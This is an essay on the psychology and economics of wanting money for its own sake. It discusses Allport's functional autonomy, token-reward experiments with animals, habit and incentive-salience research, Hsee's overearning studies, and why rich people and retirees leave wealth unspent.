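Allport lists art, science, religion and love among the pursuits that nobody ever completes. He did not include wealth, but his rule seems to fit it well, because making money, unlike building a boat, is never finished. On his account, a woman who wants £30,000 for a deposit on a flat would lose the motive once she has the money, but a man who just wants to be richer would stay driven. The rule might also explain why someone like the retired shopkeeper raises his target whenever he gets near it, since reaching it would leave him with nothing to strive for.

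A pursuit can be endless, as laundry is, without anyone coming to love it, though. It also matters whether the person is attached to making money or to having it. Making money, unlike having it, is a skill that can always improve, like the craftsman's, and an investor whose methods have become routine ought to get bored. Mill and Allport also describe different characters. Mill's man is happy because he possesses money, whereas Allport's would be driven by the gap between what he has and what he might have, and could go on for decades without ever enjoying the money he has.

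### The later theory

Allport revised the idea for the rest of his career. *Theories of Personality* (Feist and Feist, 2021) describes the version he published in 1961, which distinguishes two levels. *Perseverative* functional autonomy covers behaviour that just keeps going. *Propriate* functional autonomy covers motives tied to a person's sense of self, which Allport called the "proprium". C. George Boeree's *Gordon Allport* illustrates the first with someone who took up smoking as a teenage rebel and now smokes because he can't quit, and the second with someone whose parents punished him for selfishness and who is now generous because he values generosity.

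Allport's division is useful for understanding attitudes to money because it separates the man who spends little out of routine from the man for whom thrift is part of who he is. It also avoids using studies of rats to explain vocations, because Allport put the rats' behavior and addictions on the lower level.

Allport also listed eight things that are not functionally autonomous, including biological drives, behaviour that still needs a primary reward, habits that are still forming and some neurotic symptoms. The last two are hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1937, when he answered McDougall by saying that only a habit that is still forming has driving power, and used neuroses as evidence for autonomy.

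The main complaint against the theory is that it names what happens without explaining it. To say that a rich man still saves because his saving has become functionally autonomous only repeats that he still saves after the need has gone. Allport came close to admitting this. He said that the change reflects the purposive nature of human beings, that nobody would understand it properly until more was known about the brain, and that there was no simple test of whether a given motive was autonomous. He told an interviewer that the idea was more or less self-evident. Feist and Feist judge that he relied more on philosophical speculation and common sense than on research, and that his theory is hard to falsify.

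That verdict is fair to the general theory but a little harsh on its applications. The claim that a particular person's motive has become independent predicts that the motive will survive if the original need disappears and nothing else takes the need's place. Allport could not say which motives will become independent, how long it takes or what would reverse it. Answering those questions requires an account of learning, and he thought other psychologists' accounts were too mechanical.

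### When the change is a gain

Feist and Feist explain that Allport regarded acquiring new motives as part of becoming a mature person. He did not think something had gone wrong when a means became an end. In his 1937 paper he argued that children start out completely selfish and would remain so if their motives could not change. He gave the example of a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when nobody would praise a sound one and shoddy work would pay better.

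The workman has given up some of the income he originally worked for, and the mother has given up the secure old age she once hoped her son would provide. These may well be lost ends, but few people would want to cure the workman or the mother. Failing the sacrifice test therefore doesn't show that a person is worse off.

Allport used the same principle to explain phobias, shell-shock and the prisoner who comes to love his shackles, so a motive's independence does not make it good either. That depends on what the new end is worth and what the person gave up for it. The workman's customers get furniture that lasts, and the son has someone who will stand by him. The businessman who wrecks his health for a firm that had already made him secure needs a similar benefit, other than the firm's size, to justify the sacrifice.

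Ends can also turn into means. In a 1982 experiment that Ghibellini and Meier describe, McGraw and Fiala interrupted students working on a jigsaw puzzle. Those who knew beforehand that they would be paid for taking part were less likely to go back and finish it. The experiment had only forty students, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: the paid students had come to earn a fee and had already earned it.

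## How do learning and habit detach a reward from its purpose?

Psychologists who study learning have proposed mechanisms specific enough to answer the questions Allport left open about how motives become independent. A token may keep the value it gained from the rewards it once bought, an action may turn into a habit, or a signal of reward may start to attract an animal directly, even if the animal no longer enjoys the reward. Any of these could keep someone acquiring money, but they lead to different predictions about what happens once the money has no use.

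### Chimpanzees and poker chips

The classic experiments on conditioned reinforcers, or tokens that have become rewarding, used chimpanzees. In the 1930s John Wolfe, at Yale, taught six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a slot machine that delivered a grape for each chip. *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account in Natural History, reports that the chimpanzees at first found the chips less interesting than toys. Once they could use the machine, they would lift a heavy handle for chips as readily as for grapes. Moos, a six-year-old male, earned 185 chips in ten minutes, brushing each one to the floor to get at the next. He and a female called Bimba would even work for chips they could not spend until the following day.

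The two chimpanzees that the magazine called "money-mad" kept track of what the chips would buy. Within a few days they stopped picking up brass slugs that fitted the slot but produced no grapes, and they would not lift the handle to earn slugs. When Wolfe introduced blue chips worth two grapes, they passed over the white ones worth one. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes another test, in which Wolfe deprived three chimpanzees of either food or water for 16 hours and then offered them a choice of chips. They generally chose the chips that bought whatever they were short of.

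Moos also worked less when he already had chips. When he started with none, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes, but after being given 30 chips he lifted it only 13 times. Wolfe inferred that chimpanzees lose interest in earning as their savings grow. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Moos started with none he kept working long after his thirtieth chip. Perhaps being given chips led him to expect more of them. Most misers would not slow down so sharply after a small gift.

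In 1937 John Cowles used tokens as the reward for teaching chimpanzees new tasks. This is better evidence that the tokens were rewarding than an animal repeating an old routine would be, because habit alone wouldn't lead a chimpanzee to learn something new for a token. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe and Cowles as evidence that chimpanzees associate a token with a food's value and respond to the two in similar ways. Neither finding shows that the chimpanzees wanted tokens for their own sake.

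A psychologist saw a capuchin monkey called Trader bartering with visitors at the San Diego zoo, took him home and taught him to exchange coloured chips for food. Trader sometimes handed over yellow chips, which bought nothing, usually just after eating a lot of his favourite food. Natural History's explanation was that he liked making deals, which would fit Lea and Webley's idea of an instinct for trade. But he may just as well have been repeating a routine he had practised for years. Either way, his behaviour isn't evidence of hoarding, because he was giving the chips away.

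Money differs from most laboratory tokens because it buys nearly everything. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1953 that a token exchangeable for several rewards should be stronger and more durable than a token for one, because its owner will usually want at least one of them. Lea and Webley had complained that hardly any animal experiments used such tokens. DeFulio and colleagues used them with pigeons, which pecked one key to switch on small lights and another to trade the lights for food or water. When water was scarce, the pigeons earned more of the white lights, which they could trade for either, than of the lights they could trade for only one. This was the first lasting effect of its kind shown in animals other than humans.

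The same pigeons saved up more lights before trading them when the researchers increased the number of pecks needed to open an exchange. People do something similar when they visit a distant bank once a month instead of every day. Tokens can therefore pile up because spending them is troublesome, even if their appeal hasn't changed.

### The raccoon that would not let go

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they described trying to train a raccoon to put money in a piggy bank for an exhibit. He quickly learned to pick up a coin for food, but he had trouble letting go of it. When the Brelands required two coins, he spent up to several minutes rubbing them together "in a most miserly fashion" and dipping them into the piggy bank. The rubbing got worse over time, although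 it earned him nothing.

Pigs were just as troublesome. At first a pig eagerly carried large wooden coins to its bank, usually four or five for each helping of food. After some weeks or months it started dropping the coins on the way, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. One pig eventually needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough to eat.

That pig repeatedly gave up meals to play with money, so food looks like a lost end under a literal reading of the sacrifice test. The Brelands instead thought both animals were treating the coins as food, since raccoons rub and wash their prey and pigs root for their food. They called this *instinctive drift*, meaning that a trained action gradually gives way to an instinctive one.

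The effect of hunger supports them. The Brelands found that making the animals hungrier strengthened the behaviour. If a pig had come to value coins independently of food, hunger should have had no effect on its attachment to them, or should have made it take them to the bank faster. Its appetite seems to have been driving the behaviour, but directed at the coins instead of the food.

In *A study of misbehavior*, Boakes and colleagues (1978) studied rats that delivered ball bearings in exchange for food or water. The rats took longer to hand over a bearing when the reward was food. This difference fits a feeding instinct better than a simple reluctance to part with something valuable, which should have slowed the rats when the reward was water as well. However, food may just have been the bigger reward. The rats were also slower with nylon bearings than with metal ones, so the feel of the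 token seems to have mattered too.

These animals fit Lea and Webley's account of money as a drug better than Mill's account of the miser, because the coins triggered behaviour that evolved for food even though they weren't food. This is difficult to extend to people, who don't usually respond to coins as if they were food and now keep most of their money in a form they can't touch.

### The value of a token that nobody spends

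A simple rule from learning theory shows how a token could keep its value after it had lost its use:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

Here *V* is the value the learner gives the token, *r* is the reward an exchange brings, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each exchange, the learner moves *V* a fraction α of the way towards *r*, so *V* rises when the exchange brings more than expected and falls when it brings less.

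Suppose a token has always bought a reward worth 1, so *V* is 1, and α is 0.2. Then the shop closes, and every attempt to exchange the token brings nothing. *V* falls to 0.8 after one attempt, 0.64 after two, and about 0.11 after ten. A slower learner, with an α of 0.05, would still value the token at about 0.6 after ten attempts. But someone who never tries to exchange the token gets no new value of *r*, so *V* stays at 1 however long the shop has been closed.

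Under this rule, learning therefore depends more on how often a person spends than on how much time passes. A woman who tries to spend her money every day would learn in ten days what a woman who tries once a year would learn in ten years. This is one way a saver could come to overvalue money without making a mistake she could notice, because her savings felt valuable when she last used them and she has had no disappointing purchase since.

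People don't learn only in this way, however. A saver who hears on the news that her banknotes will be worthless from Monday can revise their value at once, without repeatedly failing to spend them. Even the chimpanzees don't quite fit the rule, because a single stored value for each chip would not change with thirst. They must have learned a separate value for each condition or, more simply, remembered what each chip bought. The rule describes the value a token keeps when nobody thinks about its use. That may fairly describe some savers on most days, but not what they would do if told that their money had become useless.

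### Habits in rats

A habit involves no stored value for the reward at all. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed outcome devaluation, the laboratory form of the use test, to detect habits in rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain the procedure in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
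3. They put the rat back with the lever and count its presses, but deliver no pellets.

Withholding the pellets during the test keeps the rat from learning then that pressing now brings something unpleasant. It will press less only if it remembers that the lever produced pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them.

Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link between the situation and the action. Early in training, the rat presses because it wants a pellet, but eventually the sight of the lever is enough to make it press. These results are more informative than Allport's example of well-fed rats following their old routes, because the moderately trained rats show that a rat can stop when it is still acting for a purpose.

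### Are there such habits in people?

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same pattern in people in 2009. Their 31 volunteers pressed keys to earn M&Ms and Fritos. Some practised for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant. Afterwards, those who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had practised for three did not.

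De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by extended practice and failed each time. In one experiment, students at Cambridge learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected one wrist. Another experiment used loud noise instead of shocks, and a third used a game in which players read on the screen that some rewards had lost their value. The other two copied Tricomi's procedure in New York and Amsterdam. The New York volunteers who practised for three days made 8,642 presses on average, against 1,897 for those who practised for one. Both groups cut back on the snack they had tired of, with no sign that the extra practice mattered.

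Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, repeated Tricomi's experiment on a larger scale, with 306 people in four laboratories, and again found no effect of longer training. But 212 of those people barely changed their behaviour after eating their fill, including about two-thirds of those with only a day's practice. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further practice adds nothing. In an exploratory analysis, however, more practice did increase habits among people who reported little anxiety and worry.

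A simpler explanation is that many people still wanted the snacks. A volunteer who has eaten enough Fritos knows she won't have to eat the ones she earns, and she may keep pressing in case she wants some later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The evaluation of devaluation* by replacing the snacks with money. Their 107 students in Málaga pressed keys to collect gold bars and diamonds, which counted equally towards a cash payment. A message then announced that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

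Seventy-one of the students cut back sharply on the treasure that now cost them money, and the other 36 mostly pressed less for it too. If anything, longer practice made students less habitual, since 77 per cent of the heavily trained students cut back sharply, compared with 56 per cent of the others. Students who carried on pressing were more likely to rate the costly treasure as pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar link between ratings and behaviour in the earlier snack data.

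This makes Pool's interpretation less convincing but does not rule it out. The links were modest, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.32, and leave most of the differences between people unexplained. The Málaga experiment also made the reward harmful, whereas the question about savers is whether they keep acquiring something merely useless. A person might absent-mindedly collect worthless gold bars but pay attention once each bar costs her money. However, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues could not reproduce the result about anxiety.

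Experiments using other methods do show that practice strengthens habits in people. In Oh and Collins's *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), volunteers learned which keys moved an orange figure through a maze, then learned to move a blue figure, for which two of the keys were swapped. When the two figures appeared in mixed order, people who had practised with the orange one 600 times were more likely to use its keys for the blue one by mistake than people who had practised 200 times. But the difference appeared mainly between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the figure reached its place in the maze, and most people had corrected themselves by the end of the three seconds allowed.

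A mistake that lasts a second does not explain lifelong thrift, because someone who declines a holiday has plenty of time to correct herself. Habit more plausibly explains the small, frequent actions that add up to saving, such as walking past a café or transferring money on payday. Laboratory training may also be too brief to settle the question. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, and that practice spread over time seems to build them better than a few long sessions. It also stresses that habits depend heavily on their surroundings. If thrift is a habit, moving house or changing banks should therefore disrupt it, whereas a love of money should persist.

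### Wanting without liking

In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a theory of addiction that separates liking a reward from wanting it. *Liking* is the pleasure a reward gives. *Wanting*, in their technical sense, is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on attention and action. They call this pull *incentive salience*. It differs from a considered wish, since a smoker may feel the pull of a cigarette packet while wishing to quit.

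The theory grew partly out of work on dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal each other. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain will starve beside a dish of food. Yet if an experimenter puts sugar on their tongues, they lick their lips just as other rats do. They seem to still like food but no longer want it. Robinson and Berridge argued that addictive drugs do roughly the opposite. Repeated use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and anything associated with it, so users want the drug more while their pleasure in it stays the same or fades.

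Animals can be so attracted to a signal of reward that they lose the reward itself. If a lever slides into a rat's cage a few seconds before each pellet drops into a dish, some rats wait at the dish, but others run to the lever and gnaw it, although the pellet arrives whatever they do. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit a key to signal grain to pigeons, but withheld the grain if a pigeon pecked the key. The pigeons kept pecking. Something similar probably happened with the Brelands' raccoon, since the coin had become a signal of food and he handled it as if it were food.

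Whether a reward's pull outlasts its purpose depends on what causes the pull. In 2013 Berridge and Mike Robinson reported that the pull can change as soon as the state of the body does. They taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it. They could not have gradually relearned the lever's value, because they had not yet tasted the salt while craving it. A pull that depends on a bodily need should vanish just as quickly when the need does. But if the brain's response has itself become oversensitive, as Terry Robinson and Berridge believe happens in addiction, the pull can persist for years after the reward has stopped being enjoyable.

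The evidence in people is thinner. In an experiment that Mike Le Pelley and colleagues published in 2015, people searched a screen for a particular shape while trying to ignore a coloured circle. The circle's colour showed whether a large or small payment was available, but looking at the circle cancelled the payment. People looked at it more often when its colour signalled a large payment, so they lost large payments more often than small ones. This is the closest human parallel to the pigeons' behaviour, and it involves real money, but it concerns only where people's eyes went for a fraction of a second. Some patients with Parkinson's disease also begin gambling or buying compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine. This suggests that dopamine can intensify human pursuits, but not that the patients enjoy them less.

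Questionnaires are little help in measuring the pull that the theory describes, because people can report a considered wish, which the pull may contradict. De Wit and colleagues, for example, asked volunteers how much they wanted to eat each snack "right now", and the answers fell after people had eaten their fill. Researchers have to infer the pull from effort or attention, which may have other causes. They also can't read pleasure from an adult's face as easily as from a rat's.

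### Which of these is a final desire?

The mechanisms should look different if a saver's money stopped buying anything.

| Mechanism | What the saver would do | Would she learn a new way to get money? | Would she enjoy having it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | Lose interest after failed purchases, but not if she never tries to spend | Yes | Probably |
| Habit | Keep to old routines in familiar surroundings | No | Not necessarily |
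| Incentive salience | Feel drawn to money when something reminds her of it | Yes, while she feels the pull | Not necessarily |

Acting out of habit resembles having a final desire, or wanting something for its own sake, but doesn't involve one. Someone who transfers £200 into savings every payday out of routine isn't trying to achieve anything by it, and wouldn't look for another way to save if the bank closed her account.

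Stored value is the best candidate for Mill's love of money. A woman whose balance feels good to her even when she isn't thinking of what it would buy is pursuing it for no further reason. On Timothy Schroeder's account, in which reward-based learning creates new desires, a final desire may be nothing more than that. But the chimpanzees lost interest in slugs within days, and most people abandon a currency when it collapses. If the woman would do the same, her attachment to money still depends on what it buys, even if she seldom thinks about that. To be as independent as Allport supposed, the attachment would have to survive her learning that the money was useless. None of these experiments produced a token that animals or people went on wanting after they learned it was useless.

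Incentive salience is harder to classify. A man who feels compelled to check his balance ten times a day is drawn to the money itself, so in a weak sense he wants it as an end. But unlike Mill's contented miser, he may get no pleasure from it and, on reflection, wish he could stop. Deleting his banking app should weaken the urge by removing the reminder, whereas a man who loved money would still want to check his balance and would phone the bank instead.

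## Do people in experiments earn more than they can use?

Outcome devaluation experiments test whether people stop working for a reward they no longer want. Rich savers, though, usually still like what money buys but may already have more money than they can use. In *Overearning* (2013), the psychologist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues recreated that situation in the laboratory. They defined overearning as giving up leisure to work and earn beyond one's needs, and reported that people do it even when it makes them less happy.

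Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work far fewer hours a century later. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, but the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. These figures don't show that anyone earns too much, since people may think bigger houses and better medical care are worth the extra hours. To call someone an overearner, a researcher has to know how much that person can use.

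### Chocolates that nobody could take home

Hsee's volunteers each sat at a computer with headphones on for five minutes. They could relax to piano music or press a key to interrupt it with a brief noise like wood being sawn. The music represented leisure and the noise represented work. Some volunteers earned a chocolate for every 20 noises, and others needed 120. In the next five minutes they could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked, but they knew from the start that they had to leave the rest behind. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working* adds that the volunteers' only goal was to make themselves as happy as possible.

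The volunteers in this experiment had almost no reason to earn chocolates except to eat them. They could not keep any for an emergency or leave them to anyone, and the work was unpleasant by design. Yet those on the high rate earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, so about 60 per cent of their work was wasted. They could probably have foreseen this, since the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that a separate group, given a description of the task, judged that about four chocolates would be best. One or two spare chocolates might be sensible in case of unexpected hunger, but six seems excessive.

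Volunteers on the low rate earned an average of 2.5 chocolates. Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough, and called this *mindless accumulation*. Their main evidence was that people worked about the same amount whatever the rate. The averages work out to roughly 215 noises on the high rate and 300 on the low one. If everyone had worked just long enough to earn four chocolates, the figures would have been 80 and 480. But 480 noises in five minutes is 1.6 a second, so some low earners may have run out of time before they had as many chocolates as they wanted.

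### Asking first

The reward in the second experiment was jokes, which let the researchers give overearning a drawback without making anyone eat too much. A computer took three minutes to show each volunteer all the jokes he or she had earned, so every extra joke left less time to read the others. The best number averaged 6.6, or about 27 seconds a joke. Volunteers who went straight to work earned an average of 11.3, which left 16 seconds for each joke. The other half, whom the researchers first asked how many jokes they wanted, earned 6.9 and reported being happier at the end.

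Asking the question cut the excess by more than nine-tenths. Someone who wanted jokes just to have them would have named a large number, or named a small one and kept earning after reaching it. Most of the volunteers seem to have known how much was enough, but did not think about it until someone asked.

The question may have done more than direct their attention, though, because people who have just named a number may feel bound to keep to it, or may take the question as a hint that more is not better. But keeping to the number would not have made them happier unless it was a good one. A bigger problem is that Hsee tried the question only with jokes, which nobody is likely to enjoy owning, so it might have less effect on people earning money.

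### A limit on earnings

In the third experiment, the researchers used chocolates again and lowered the requirement to ten noises per chocolate. When volunteers had earned twelve, the researchers told some of them by message that they could earn no more but could keep listening to the noise, and told the others that they could continue earning. Chuniversiteit reports that those with the limit earned about 9 chocolates on average and those without it about 15, but both groups ate about 7. *The Retirement Game*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that those with the limit were also happier while earning and while eating.

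The people without a limit could have stopped whenever they liked, so their freedom to earn more seems to have made them worse off. The people with a limit listened to less noise, which suggests that few enjoyed making it. But the limit also stopped them from earning more, so they may still have enjoyed earning.

Andy Lattal, a psychologist who studies how rewards shape behaviour, suggested in *Overearning?*, on the Aubrey Daniels website, that accumulation itself might have rewarded the volunteers. He complained that Hsee had not looked for the reward, and thought the research showed only that college students earned more chocolates than they ate. If he is right, the chocolates would be a small example of acquiring as an end. But people who enjoyed accumulating should have been happier without a limit. Lattal distrusts self-ratings of happiness, but what people did with the jokes also counts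 against his suggestion, because asking how many they wanted to read should not have stopped them enjoying the accumulation. The next chocolate could have had the pull that Robinson and Berridge call incentive salience, which does not require pleasure, but the pull would have to be weak if such a simple question could overcome it.

"Mindless" is also a little too strong. The averages imply that people listened to about 300 noises when each chocolate took 120 to earn, 215 when it took 20 and 150 when it took 10. This comparison across experiments is rough, and the message at twelve chocolates may have prompted some people to stop. But it suggests that people do ease off when earning gets easier, though not nearly enough. They also ate more when chocolates took fewer noises to earn, so what counted as enough was not completely fixed.

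### One decision at a time

People may overearn because they decide about each piece of work separately, a tendency economists call *narrow bracketing*. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* describes an experiment on this with workers recruited online. The researchers kept the possible combined outcomes the same, but varied how much of each outcome the workers chose and how much came automatically. Workers who added everything up should have made the same decision each time, but the workers' average willingness to work differed by 13 to 28 per cent.

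A volunteer who has earned nine chocolates may think a tenth is worth listening to twenty more noises if she forgets that she will eat only four. Carroll's tailor makes the same mistake when he agrees to wait another year for his money. Asking people how much they want in total makes them consider the whole series of decisions.

People can also name a limit for money when asked to imagine having it. In *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, 1,504 people across five studies imagined lottery wins of different sizes. On average, they expected to be happiest with about £10 million and less happy with more, although the peak came at smaller amounts for some groups than for others. This suggests that most people do not want unlimited money, but an ordinary earner would hardly ever reach a limit of £10 million.

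### Greedy people overearn more

*When enough is not enough* (2020), from Tilburg University in the Netherlands, tested whether greed explains why some people overearn more than others, a difference that inattention does not explain. *Disentangling greed and self interest* (Evans, Hoyer and Seuntjens, 2024) describes greed as dissatisfaction with what one has, combined with an insatiable desire for more. Researchers measure it as a lasting trait with a seven-item questionnaire.

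In a laboratory study of 153 people, greedier people overearned more. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that greedier people overearn because they care more about pursuing wealth, since they found the work just as unpleasant as others did. In another study, of 472 people, greedier people valued money more relative to time.

These results are the best evidence that some overearners want more and are not merely failing to think about how much they need. They do not establish a final desire, because a person can care about wealth for the sake of security or status and bring the same attitude to a task that offers neither. *Dispositional greed*, which introduced the questionnaire, found that high scorers tend to be more impulsive and have less self-control, so they may also be less likely to stop and ask how much they need. Researchers could test this by asking greedy volunteers Hsee's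 question before they start work. If they overearn only because they haven't thought about it, they should then cut back as much as everyone else.

The Tilburg researchers also ran the laboratory task a second time, and 133 of the original 185 participants came back. Overearning was lower the second time but had not disappeared, and greedier people still did more of it. People probably learned from having earned too much before, though they may also have been tired of the task, and the 52 who did not return may have differed from those who did.

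### Points for ice cream

In an earlier paper, *Medium Maximization* (2003), Hsee and colleagues studied what happens when people work for a *medium*, a token such as points or money that they receive immediately for their effort. A medium has no value in itself but can be exchanged for something valuable. The researchers found that introducing a medium can change which reward people choose, even when the same rewards are available without it.

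AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which students could work for six minutes to earn a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes to earn a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose vanilla, which was generally the more popular flavour. Another group earned 60 points for the six-minute task or 100 for the seven-minute task. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. Both groups had the same choice of work and ice cream, but more than half of the second group worked the extra minute and took the pistachio.

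Hsee and his colleagues attributed such results to three illusions. The ice-cream experiment shows an illusion of advantage, because 100 points look better than 60 even if they buy something worse. A medium can create an illusion of certainty when someone earns a guaranteed number of points but can exchange them only for a gamble. It can also create an illusion of linearity when further effort brings smaller and smaller benefits. Suppose every hour of work earns ten points, but the first ten points buy a meal and the next ten only a second dessert. Both hours look equally worthwhile to a worker who counts points.

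The last illusion may be the most relevant to wealth. A rich lawyer's thousandth billed hour adds as much to her bank balance as her first, but it probably improves her life much less. If she valued the two hours equally because they paid the same, her mistake would be similar to money illusion.

But people could behave this way without wanting the medium for its own sake. The students exchanged their points for ice cream and had no chance to show whether they would have liked to keep them. They seem to have used the points as a quick guide to which option was better. For some, this may even have been reasonable, since pistachio required more points and a higher price often indicates a better product.

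Spiller and Ariely, in *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on…* (2020), found that how much people value a medium depends a good deal on what it can buy. That shouldn't matter much if people want the medium for itself. Spiller and Ariely argued that a gift card should be worth as much as the best thing its owner can get with it, and that adding another use cannot make the card worse, because the owner can ignore it. Yet in two experiments with 2,205 people in total, adding a less attractive use lowered the value people put on the medium. People seemed to average the values of the different uses, so someone who values the best use of a card at $10 and another use at $6 might value the card at $8.

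This error is the opposite of a love of money, since people valued the medium at less than its best use. It disappeared when people first stated their preferences among the uses, much as overearning almost disappeared when people first said how many jokes they wanted. In both cases, people seem to have judged the thing in front of them without considering what they would do with it. Simmel thought people lose sight of their ends because their attention is limited, and these experiments suggest that they can often regain sight of them with a little help.

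There appear to be no direct replications of the ice-cream experiment. The closest to a replication of overearning is the Tilburg research, which found it again in two laboratory studies of greed. Another of Hsee's findings has replicated better than many in psychology. In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) mostly replicated his 1998 work on how people's valuations change when they judge things separately. In one of his examples, people who saw only one serving would pay more for an overfilled small cup of ice cream than for an underfilled large cup that held more. The replication is a little reassuring about his methods, but it is not evidence about chocolates or points.

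### From five minutes to a working life

"We're not claiming our result directly applies to real life," Hsee told Chicago Booth Review, though he thought it might. He considered the artificial task an advantage, because if people still overearn after the researcher has removed every good reason to, those reasons can't be the cause. This is a fair argument that mindless accumulation exists, but it doesn't show how much of people's actual work is due to it.

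The small stakes probably exaggerate the problem. A volunteer who earns six chocolates too many has lost a couple of minutes of piano music, which may not be worth the trouble of planning. People presumably think harder about whether to work for another ten years. But the mistake is also easier to notice in the laboratory, where the uneaten chocolates are on the table within ten minutes. A saver may never find out that she has more than she will ever use, because she might still need the money as long as she lives.

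The noise is also a poor stand-in for many jobs. Hsee argued that most people do not enjoy their work and that work could be more painful than the noise. But *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which would not support a young winner for life, but in one American study those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Some of them may have been overearning, and others may have liked their jobs or their colleagues. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or reduced their hours, so they had evidently thought about how much they wanted to work.

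Inattention is most plausible as an explanation when people have never asked themselves how much they need. The retired shopkeeper had asked, but he kept raising his answer, so reminding him to think about how much is enough would probably just lead him to pick another number.

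## Why do the rich and the retired keep so much unspent?

A volunteer who overearns in a laboratory gives up a few minutes of piano music. Household accounts are a harder test, because they show what people do with their own money over decades. Economists usually interpret these accounts with the *life-cycle model*, which Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg proposed in 1954. In its simplest form, people save while they work only so that they can spend when they retire. A woman who knew when she would die, and did not care about leaving anything, would spend all her money by then. Because she doesn't know, she will probably die with some money left, but she should still run her savings down as she gets older and has fewer years to pay for.

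The very rich save far more than they could need for later spending, and many retired people draw on their savings slowly or not at all. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the idea that people save in order to spend later.

In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, the economist Christopher Carroll (2000) compared surveys of American households from 1983 to 1995 with a version of the life-cycle model in which people also save against uncertainty. The model predicted average wealth fairly well, but only because it overestimated the wealth of typical households, which offset a large underestimate for the richest 1 per cent. Assuming that the rich are unusually patient did not close the gap. The model also implied that the richest should be spending their wealth quickly by about age 80, but in the surveys their wealth levelled off around 65 and did not noticeably fall. The lack of decline may be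 partly an illusion, because wealthier people tend to live longer and so make up more of the oldest age groups.

The very richest people have too much money to spend on things that get used up. Carroll calculated that Bill Gates, who then had about $40 billion, would have had to spend over $10 million a day to stop getting richer, assuming a return of 10 per cent a year. Buying houses and paintings would have done little to reduce his fortune, since they would have become part of it.

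For ordinary retirees, the best recent evidence comes from *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (De Nardi, French and colleagues, 2021; later version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2025), which uses a survey that has followed Americans aged 70 and over since the 1990s. Single people with low lifetime incomes had little wealth and drew it down. Better-off single people spent theirs slowly, and the median wealth of surviving couples in the top third of lifetime income grew until they were almost 90.

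### Putting wealth in the utility function

Carroll's solution was to change the assumption about what people want. Economists represent a person's preferences with a *utility function*, a formula that gives a higher number to outcomes she likes better. In the simplest life-cycle model, that number depends only on spending. Carroll made it depend on wealth itself as well, and called the result the "capitalist spirit" model, after Max Weber's account of the pursuit of wealth for its own sake.

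Suppose a woman has a lifetime total of *x* to divide between spending, *c*, and wealth that she keeps, *w*. In the version that Carroll solved, she chooses the division that makes this as large as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{c} + \ln(1 + w), \qquad c + w = x$$

The first term is the value of spending and the second is the value of keeping. Both grow as she has more, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. If she already spends *c*, a little more spending adds value at the rate 1/*c*². If she already keeps *w*, keeping a little more adds value at the rate 1/(1 + *w*). When she does some of each, the two rates must be equal, or she could do better by moving money from one use to the other. So *c*² = 1 + *w*, and replacing *w* with *x* − *c* gives:

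$$c = \frac{-1 + \sqrt{5 + 4x}}{2}$$

When this formula gives more than *x*, she spends everything, because she can't spend money that she doesn't have.

| Total, *x* | Spends, *c* | Keeps, *w* | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

With a total of 1, she spends it all, because the last bit she spends is worth exactly as much to her as the first bit she would keep. With 11, she spends 3, because at that point spending a little more and keeping a little more add value at the same rate, 1/9 per unit. With 109, she has about ten times as much money but spends only about three times as much. As *x* grows, the share she keeps approaches 100 per cent.

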